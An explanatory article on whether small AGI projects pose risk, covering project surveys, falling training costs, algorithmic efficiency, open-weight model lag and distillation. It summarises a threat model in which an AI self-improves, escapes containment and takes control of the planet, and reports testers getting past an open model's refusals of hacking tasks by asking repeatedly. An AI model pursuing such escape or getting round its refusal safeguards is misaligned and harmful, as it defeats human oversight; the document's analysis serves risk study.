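# Small AGI projects: how size and resources affect the risk

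## What counts as a small AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains at about human level or above. Very large companies run the best-known attempts to build it, but university groups, start-ups with a dozen engineers and individuals programming in their spare time are trying too. Researchers disagree about whether any of these smaller projects could produce a dangerous system. Some expect small teams or open communities to speed up and perhaps build AGI first, either because it requires a new idea rather than more computing power, or because the price of a given capability keeps falling. Others expect large companies to stay ahead by spending more, so that many stronger systems would already exist by the time a small project built its own.

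What counts as a small AGI project depends largely on what "AGI" and "small" mean. Generality separates AGI from most software. Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could do almost nothing else. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) defines AGI by generality alone, and points out that a general system need not be very sophisticated. The level of ability also matters when assessing danger, because a program that does everything badly is not a threat, so the definition used here includes "about human level or above". AI far beyond human level is usually called superintelligence.

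A small AGI project has far fewer staff and far less money and computing power than the frontier developers of its time, the few organisations that train the most capable models. Both definitions depend on the state of the field at the time. OpenAI began in 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, which made it one of the richest AI projects, but a company with $1 billion today would have far less money than the leaders.

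### Measures of size

Headcount is the easiest measure of a project's size to find, and often the only one that outsiders can check. Money is the next most visible. What a project can build depends more directly on the computing power it has for training and for running the finished system, the data it can train on, and its access to models that other people have already trained.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for ordinary language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

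Running the model takes far less compute than training it. The corresponding rule for running is two operations per parameter per token, so this example model would have to process three trillion tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it. A project without the compute to train the model may therefore be able to run it easily if someone provides the parameters. But running thousands of copies around the clock requires a data centre, even if someone else trained the model.

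Similarly, a project's budget doesn't fully determine what data and models it can get. Anybody can download large collections of public text, but a big company's private user records are unavailable at almost any price. Three people with a rented machine can start from a published model that cost far more to train than they could ever raise.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is the clearest current case of a project that is small by headcount but large by funding. In July 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 counted 33 people on LinkedIn who gave SSI as their employer (*Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？*, 2026). It also cited a market-data firm's figure of $7 billion already raised, and press reports that the chipmaker Nvidia was about to add $5 billion. Without Nvidia's money, that is over $200 million for each person listed, though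 a LinkedIn count is only a rough guide to staff numbers.

SSI had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion at the time, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). The company said Nvidia's investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months. Its co-founder Daniel Levy described its approach as "a small, cracked team" (slang for very skilled) with "a big computer". A month later, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that a first product might be close.

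Frontier developers spend far more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which draws on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had also committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing power.

SSI's $7 billion is a twentieth of what Anthropic has raised and less than a hundredth of what Anthropic has promised to spend on compute. SSI certainly has a small team, but $7 billion is enough money to make it a doubtful example of a small project. If SSI built AGI, that would be strong evidence that AGI needs few people, but no evidence that it can be built cheaply.

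A large project can also be far from training a leading AI model. The Human Brain Project, a European programme to simulate the brain, listed 140 participating institutions in 2020 but was never close to training one. Other groups are small but belong to companies that could quickly expand them. Fitzgerald and colleagues put the AGI work of the Chinese technology companies Baidu and Tencent in their second-lowest size grade because few people there were working on AGI, though either company could have multiplied that number in a month.

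### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

The fullest attempts to count AGI projects come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation. Its director, Seth Baum, carried out the first, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). He went through eleven technical survey papers, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and two online lists, also ran keyword searches, and found 45 projects in 30 countries.

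Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues added Crunchbase (a database of companies), GitHub (a site where programmers publish code) and suggestions from readers of the first survey to their search. They counted 72 active projects with a presence in 37 countries. The higher count mostly doesn't reflect growth, because their new information showed that at least 70 projects had already been active in 2017. Only 15 of the 72 had started since then.

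The first survey found every large project but only 13 of the 28 that the later search placed in the lowest size grade for 2017. Six projects were active that year without any public trace, and Fitzgerald and colleagues guessed that about as many had no public trace in 2020. They searched mainly in English and used only public material, so their count of 72 is a minimum. Anyone who wants to monitor or regulate small projects has to do so without a complete list.

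Two of their rules also affect the result. They counted a project as active if it had shown any sign of activity within three years, even a blog post, which inflates the survival rate. And they left out work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, unless the people doing it said they were aiming at AGI. There was too much of it to go through project by project. In hindsight this is a big omission, since all of today's frontier models use deep learning.

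Fitzgerald and colleagues graded size by full-time staff, then adjusted for part-time helpers, outside collaborators, publications, funding and results. The largest projects had over a hundred times the staff of the smallest, some of which were hobbies that took up less than one person's working week. The survey gives each project's position on open-source code (code that anyone can download) and on safety but does not break these down by size, so the counts that follow are tallied from its individual entries.

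| Size grade | Full-time staff (approximate) | Projects | With open-source code | Active on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 30 | 12 (40%) | 4 (13%) |
| Small-medium | 5 to 15 | 23 | 10 (43%) | 7 (30%) |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 13 | 7 (54%) | 4 (31%) |
| Medium-large and large | 30 or more | 6 | 4 (67%) | 3 (50%) |

The smallest projects were the least likely to be open-source, and the reason seems to be commercial. Of the 30 small projects, 18 were private companies, and only 4 of those published code for their AGI work. Of the other 12, run by academics, hobbyists and others, 8 did. The bottom row of the table, for the largest projects, covers only six cases, so its percentages mean little. A project counted as open-source if it released any of its AGI code, however little.

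The safety classifications are also generous. Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company, counts as active on safety because its website called its AI trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Susaro, also small, counts as active because it promised unprecedented safety, although its founder had dismissed a class of AGI disaster scenarios as incoherent. Fitzgerald and colleagues could not establish any position on safety for 19 of the 30 small projects. Some of those teams may have cared about safety without writing about it, since a one-person project has little reason to publish a safety policy. Even so, the figures provide little evidence of safety work among small projects.

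Most of the projects on the list have fared badly since. Of the four graded large, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind are now frontier developers. The other two were brain simulation projects. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, and Blue Brain, a Swiss project with the same founder, closed at the end of 2024. Funding does not explain the difference, since the European Commission had committed about $1 billion to the Human Brain Project over ten years, the same order of magnitude as OpenAI's early funding. Method probably explains more, though the Human Brain Project also had medical and scientific aims, so it would be unfair to judge it only as a failed attempt at AGI.

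None of the 30 small projects has become a frontier developer. Several were in decline when the survey came out: Brain2Bot had stopped in 2019, the founder of Astrum had taken a job elsewhere, and the company behind Fairy Tale had dissolved. OpenCog, an open-source project in the medium grade, continues in a rebuilt version called Hyperon. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is too recent to be in the survey. It reached the frontier within a few years, but it did so by raising enormous sums, so it was no longer a small project.

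The lack of a breakthrough from thirty small projects is weaker evidence against such projects than it may seem. If each had an independent 2% chance of a decisive breakthrough by now, the chance of seeing none would still be 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The record rules out routine success by small AGI projects, but it does not rule out a possibility that Fitzgerald and colleagues left open, that AGI might first come from "a small, underfunded group that just happens to get lucky". Assessing that possibility requires looking at what such a group would need.

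### Two harms and two tests

AGI could do great damage in two ways. Whoever controls the system might misuse it to seize power or attack others. Or the system might act against its makers' intentions because it ended up with goals they didn't mean to give it, and they might be unable to stop it.

Misuse by whoever controls the system and unintended behaviour can both happen with a project of any size, but the details differ for a small one. If a project publishes its system, everyone who downloads it controls a copy, so the makers' good character is no longer much of a safeguard. To guard against unintended behaviour, a team of five has few people to spare for testing and no separate department that could tell the founder to stop.

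A small project can also add to the risk without ever building AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a game-theoretic model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which developers race to build AGI first and can gain speed by skimping on safety. In that model, the risk is higher when there are more projects and when they are closer in capability. On this count, a field with two large projects and seventy far behind them is less worrying than a field of seventy equally capable ones. If small projects began to catch up, the large ones would have a reason to hurry.

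For a catastrophe in which the AI itself takes over, Fitzgerald and colleagues also summarise a model by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum. It deals with an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent and gains control of the planet, and it requires six conditions to hold together:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. Somebody builds the first AI that can start the process of self-improvement.
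3. Nobody contains the process or the system that comes out of it.
4. People fail to make the system's goals safe.
5. The system does not arrive at safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it, whether humans, other AIs or anything else.

The probability of the catastrophe is the product of the six conditions' probabilities, each assuming the earlier conditions hold, so one very improbable condition makes the catastrophe improbable. A project's size does not affect whether superintelligence is possible, but it strongly affects whether that project can build the first superintelligent AI and whether anything else in the world is strong enough to restrain it.

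The general question about small projects splits the same way into two tests, which apply to misuse as well as takeover. The first is whether a small project can reach a dangerous capability. It still counts if the team starts from someone else's published model and does the remaining work alone. The second is whether the result would be dangerous in a world that contains larger projects. A system that could have overwhelmed every defence in 2020 might be an ordinary nuisance in 2026 if defenders have better systems. For some kinds of harm, though, those better systems may not help, or may not help in time.

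A small project is a serious source of risk only if the answer to both questions is yes, and the answers are not independent. If a small team can build AGI because it has become cheap, richer projects could probably have afforded it earlier, and the world would have had time to adjust. A small team is much less likely to succeed by finding a method nobody else knows, but nobody would be ready if it did.

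## How the cost of a given capability falls

Two trends make it cheaper to train a model to any fixed level of ability. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more arithmetic. Methods and training data also improve, so a model needs less arithmetic to reach the same level, which researchers call a rise in algorithmic efficiency. Training a program to recognise objects in photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023).

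A small project that waits long enough can therefore afford a capability that only a frontier developer can afford now. How long it must wait depends on how fast the two trends are moving, and estimates of their speed vary widely.

### The cost formula

Suppose that reaching some capability takes K₀ dollars of training compute today. If the amount of compute needed halves every a months, and the price of compute halves every p months, then after t months the cost is

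K(t) = K₀ · 2^(−t/a) · 2^(−t/p)

K covers the compute for the training run and nothing else. Salaries, data and failed experiments come on top.

The best-known estimate of a comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation in which a model's prediction error depends on its size, the amount of text it trained on and its publication date. The effect of the date stands for progress in methods. It works out at a halving of the compute needed every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, quotes a narrower interval of 5.3 to 13 months for the same estimate. For p, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives 2.46 years, or about 30 months. (Epoch AI is a research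 group that tracks trends in the field.)

Suppose a training run costs $100 million today. The compute needed for the same capability halves every 8.4 months, or about 4.3 times in three years, which lowers the cost to $5.1 million. The price of compute halves every 30 months, or 1.2 times in three years, which lowers the cost further, to $2.2 million. While both trends continue, the cost halves every 6.6 months.

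The formula matches some real cases fairly well. In the ImageNet example, it gives a 160-fold fall in cost over four years, and the actual fall was about 200-fold. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in compute. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, compared with the thirteenth that the formula gives.

The formula does much worse on a case that Steven Byrnes (2026) discusses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later nanochat, a small open project by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The cost fell 600-fold, while the formula predicts a 7,000-fold fall. One case can't settle much, but GPT-2 was a very small model by current standards, and there are reasons to think that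 efficiency has improved more slowly for small models than for large ones.

### The newest estimates

The hardware trend has sped up a little. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, which makes p about 21 months. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then began to double yearly as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. These figures are based on purchase prices, so a small project that rents its chips may see a different trend.

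Estimates of algorithmic efficiency have changed much more. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, now guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold every year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. His guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, includes improvements to the later stages of training, which the 2024 figure leaves out. The table applies both estimates to the $100 million run.

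| Estimate of algorithmic efficiency | Compute needed halves every | Cost after three years, same chip prices | Cost after three years, chips improving 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, slow end | 14.3 months | $17.5 million | $5.3 million |
| 2024, central | 8.4 months | $5.1 million | $1.6 million |
| 2024, fast end | 4.5 months | $390,000 | $120,000 |
| Newer, slow end | 12 months | $12.5 million | $3.8 million |
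| Newer, best guess | 3.6 months | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Newer, fast end | 2.1 months | $800 | $240 |

On the newer best guess, the $100 million run costs about $30,000 after three years, but the two ends of that interval are more than 15,000-fold apart. The uncertainty about chips matters little by comparison, because Epoch AI's range for the hardware trend (36% to 66% a year) only moves the estimate between $22,000 and $40,000.

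The $240 figure is very hard to believe, and Ho is uneasy even about the central guess. GPT-2 came out almost six years before DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain that.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, gives an even faster estimate. It looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. This is close to what matters for a small project, which is trying to catch up. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive most of the result. Both took far more compute than they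 should have, so almost any later model looks efficient beside them. The objection seems right as a point about progress in the best methods of the day. Still, as the same reader accepts, a later project can match an inefficient early model with much less compute.

### Why large investors usually get there first

Lower costs help everyone who trains models, including the richest companies. In a simple model by Pilz and colleagues, a project spends i dollars on compute, and its hardware determines how many operations that buys, b = f_h(i). Its algorithms determine the performance it gets from those operations, f_a(b), so performance is f_a(f_h(i)). Because chips and algorithms both improve, the same spending gives higher performance every year.

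As efficiency improves, a given level of performance requires less spending, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. The same efficiency gains produce both effects, so when a small project benefits from the first, its larger rivals usually benefit from the second.

They illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual moving towards some Capability X. They don't give numbers, but we can calculate some with the cost formula. Suppose X costs $1 billion today, the three have steady budgets of $100 million, $1 million and $10,000, and the cost halves every 6.6 months, as in the first example. The large investor reaches X after 1.8 years, the company after 5.5 years and the individual after 9.1 years. By the time the company reaches X, costs have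 fallen a thousandfold, so the large investor's $100 million buys what $100 billion would have bought at the start.

The lag between two projects depends only on the ratio of their budgets. A hundredfold difference means a lag of 3.6 years, and each time the richer project doubles its budget, the lag grows by 6.6 months. Richer projects keep raising their budgets. GPT-3's compute cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4's reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. On these assumptions, a project whose budget stayed the same over that period would have fallen a further 2.4 years behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency grows twofold to sixfold. Over most of that range, compute grows at least as fast as efficiency.

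Large companies often get efficiency gains first, though the simple version of the model assumes that everyone gets them at the same time. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4. Large companies can also get more performance per dollar from their chips. According to Epoch AI, a dollar that Google spent on its own TPU v6e chips in late 2025 bought 5.9 times the performance of a dollar spent on Nvidia's older H100. For outside buyers, the best of the widely sold Nvidia chips gave 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while a small project has to pay Nvidia's profit margin or a cloud company's.

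Large investors have less of an advantage in two cases. The first is when performance nears a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely improves the leader's results, and everybody else catches up. The second is when a narrow model needs little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues worry that similar biological tools could help someone make a weapon. They expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models, though the developer may not notice them before other people have access.

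The model also leaves out the possibility of a small project using an AI model that someone else has trained, such as one with open weights (trained parameters that anyone can download).

### When the lag matters more than the rank

In the example above, the project with $1 million always ranks below the one with $100 million. How much this reduces the risk depends on the kind of harm. Rank matters most in contests such as financial trading, where the gain comes from beating an opponent and the better system usually wins. But some harms only require a certain level of ability. A small project becomes dangerous once it reaches that level, even if many better systems exist, unless someone has used the intervening years to prepare.

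Biology may be an area of this kind, because Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. If so, the 3.6-year lag is the important number, because governments and hospitals would have that long to prepare between the first system with the capability and cheap systems that have it.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction mathematically precise. It compares a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one whose budget stays the same, when both benefit from better chips and algorithms. It calls a measure of performance "meek" if the difference between the two developers shrinks to nothing in the long run, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up close to the limit. A measure with no upper limit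 is meek only if it grows with compute C more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly.

The same gap in ability can look small or large depending on how one measures it. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under one standard scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. A developer with roughly a hundred times the compute of its rival would therefore make about half as many errors. Suppose the small project's system fails on 2% of the steps in a task and the large one's on 1%. On a task of 100 steps, the small project's system succeeds 13% of the time and the large one's 37%. Once both error rates have fallen a hundredfold, the success rates are 98% and 99%, a difference that doesn't matter for most purposes. But the large developer's system can still complete tasks twice as long with a 50% success rate (about 6,900 steps against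 3,500).

If an attack takes a fixed number of steps, small projects eventually become able to carry it out almost as reliably as anyone else. But they may stay behind indefinitely in attacks that require outmanoeuvring a defender whose AI is also improving.

The lag also matters for enforcement, because governments can watch a few large data centres much more easily than thousands of small groups of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3x to 60x a year. It warns that limits on training compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

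### Where the efficiency gains come from

All these waiting times assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale, but there is now decent evidence that it doesn't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual improvements behind the 2024 estimate, which implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

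Most innovations saved less than half of the compute. The savings also overlapped, so a full set of changes gave only a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. After adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

Their explanation is that two innovations save more compute the larger the training run. The more important is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In their experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to about 10²² FLOP, the typical training budget of a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold saving. A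 2022 correction to the usual balance between model size and training data adds a further 3.7-fold saving at that scale. Multiplying these savings by those from smaller improvements gives a total of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period may have been only 20-fold, or about 30% a year, which is slower than the improvement in chips. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones.

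Byrnes illustrates how this affects the 8.4-month figure with a thought experiment in which the field switches to Transformers in 2018, then invents nothing until 2025 but keeps training larger models. If the Transformer's advantage grew tenfold over that range of sizes, the statistical method would still record tenfold algorithmic progress over those seven years. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer itself, better learning algorithms have improved compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or around 30% a year. He attributes the rest of what people call algorithmic progress to better data, tricks for handling long texts, adjustments to particular hardware that eventually hit a limit, and new kinds of training that add abilities without saving compute.

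Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall in cost between GPT-2 and nanochat breaks down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimising the software for the chips and 8× from better data. He offers this as a plausibility check and says he has no experience of training language models, so the individual factors shouldn't be relied on heavily.

The evidence on the role of data is better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training methods and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The newest data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency over the oldest, and the newest method gave a 3.7-fold gain. With both together, efficiency rose by 1.57 times a year, far below the 2.7 times that Ho and colleagues found and the tenfold that Ho now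 guesses. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a slower rate would be expected if gains depend on scale. The result partly favours small projects, because anyone can download the text collections that produced most of the gain. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones.

### How much of the gain reaches small projects

The evidence for scale-dependence has weak points. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so their 2023 figures rest on a very long extrapolation. They also acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as Transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap. On the other hand, they treated the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each word, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*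 cites later work in which that gain is larger and grows with compute. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, which used this design, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case with the equation C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, further improvements to A don't increase C until T catches up. A small project in that position would gain nothing from newly published algorithms. The paper also raises another possible reason for the pattern, which is that developers were scaling up and so looked for methods that work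 at large scale. If more people tried to get the most out of a small budget, they might find methods that suit one.

A project with $1 million today already gets nearly the full benefit of the Transformer. At the price Karpathy paid, about $3 per hour for each H100 chip, $1 million buys roughly 330,000 chip-hours, or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. This is far more than the 10¹⁶ FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues find a gain of only 20-fold, and more than thirty times their typical budget for 2023. Such a project would miss out on future methods that only help in runs as large as today's largest, which have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

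There is also direct evidence that small developers can benefit a great deal. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but efficiency mattered much more below it. Among major developers, the least compute needed to reach a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold in about two years. It fell nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

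The 8,000-fold figure probably overstates what small developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. Researchers normally count only the compute for the final model, so a model that learned from the outputs of a larger one (a technique called distillation) appears to have needed less compute than it did. Mertens and colleagues also found that small developers typically get less out of their compute. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as the average small developer, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. With costs halving every 6.6 months, a project at a tenfold disadvantage in efficiency would arrive almost two years later than its budget alone implies. But even within one company, the most efficient models got about 41 times as much from their compute as the least efficient, so an unusually good or lucky small team could do far better than the typical figure.

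Suppose a small project has to wait until the cost of some capability falls to a hundredth of its current level, and chips keep improving by 49% a year. If the project's efficiency improves tenfold a year, as in Ho's best guess for the field, it waits 1.7 years. If its efficiency improves by 1.57 times a year, as in Patel and Han's small models, it waits 5.4 years. A project with $1 million works at a scale between those of the two estimates, so its wait is probably between 1.7 and 5.4 years, provided it trains its model from scratch.

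## What small projects gain from larger ones

A small project that trains its own model may have to wait years before it can afford a particular capability. If a larger developer publishes a model with that capability, the project can use it immediately, paying only to run the model and make any changes it wants. Even when developers keep their best models private, the project can often pay to query them or use them to write its code.

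### Open weights

According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. At $3 per hour for each H100, the price Karpathy paid for nanochat, a run of that size would cost about $12 million. Anyone can download the model for free, without paying for the training run or the experiments that preceded it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that experiments take up most of the compute spending at AI companies.

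Running a large open model still costs a fair amount. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common, the model needs 550 gigabytes of memory, so it just fits on a server with eight H100 chips. Renting that server at $3 per chip-hour costs about $210,000 a year. A start-up with a dozen engineers could easily afford this, but most hobbyists couldn't.

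Hobbyists can use smaller models, which have improved quickly. An August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, looked at test results for over 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to average 35% on six standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri warns that developers may tune their models to such tests, so real usefulness has probably improved less than the scores.

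Downloading an open model gives a project the finished parameters but rarely what it needs to reproduce them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A small project can therefore modify the model, but it can't repeat the original training with improvements, even if it finds the money.

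On the other hand, a small project that uses an open-weight model gets full control of its copy. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that none of this works on a copy on somebody else's machine. Users with the weights can also often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers didn't need to do that with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When it occasionally refused a hacking task, they got round the refusal by asking again a few times.

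### How far behind the best open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published the latest measurement of the gap between open and closed models on 3 December 2026. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

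This kind of lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The other major releases that Raschka lists were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024) and 175 days (Ergo) behind at release.

Epoch AI avoids the dependence on release dates by averaging over time. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's. Epoch AI's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

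So the gap hasn't been closing on that measure. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended one benchmark's trend line and predicted that the gap would reach zero on the date in its title. The forecast was partly a joke, and Doubleword warned against relying on a single benchmark. Raschka found a gap of 93 days on 3 December.

These figures may all be too low for a project that wants to do something unusual. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are secret. Open models were 4–6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI suggests that open developers may work harder at raising their scores on public tests. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so the true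 frontier is further ahead than any public comparison shows.

Results for hacking, which matters more for risk than general test scores, fall in between. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Barry puts the model's successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

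The lag will probably be three or four months on familiar tasks and six to ten on unfamiliar ones. Both are much shorter than the 1.7 to 5.4 years that a project with $1 million might wait if it trained its own model. But the lag depends on what larger companies such as Moonshot, Amazon and Z.ai can build and choose to give away. And a small project that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro has no advantage over anyone else who downloads it unless it adds something of its own.

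### Further training and distillation

The cheapest way to add to a published model is to continue training it on new examples, which is usually called fine-tuning. This costs little because the model already has most of the abilities it needs. When the examples come from a stronger model, fine-tuning is a form of distillation.

DeepSeek provided the best-documented case in January 2025. It used its large reasoning model, R1, to produce about 800,000 worked examples, or some four billion tokens. It then trained several smaller models on them, including some from the Qwen2.5 series that Alibaba had already published. The table gives the scores Epoch AI reports for two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The costs cover one pass through the four billion tokens and assume six operations per parameter per token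 and Karpathy's chip price.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond | Cost of one training pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | not applicable |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | $1,500 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | $670 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | $340 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | $70 |

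Several passes through the data would multiply these costs, but even the largest student would still cost only thousands of dollars to train. Generating the examples adds about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or $600 at the same price. In practice it would probably cost several times more, because chips are less efficient when generating text and some of the answers are wrong and must be discarded.

The $670 final pass relied on about $11 million of earlier training runs, which a small project doesn't have to pay for because larger companies already have. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which would cost about $3 million at Karpathy's price. R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $8 million. These figures leave out both companies' salaries and failed experiments.

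Distillation saves less compute when the student needs broader abilities. Epoch AI finds that it reduced pre-training compute by several orders of magnitude on MATH alone but only several-fold on GPQA, and guesses that the saving for broad ability is also several-fold. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation may not explain the whole improvement. OpenAI's small "mini" models come close to the full versions in many comparisons (people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time), but they often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

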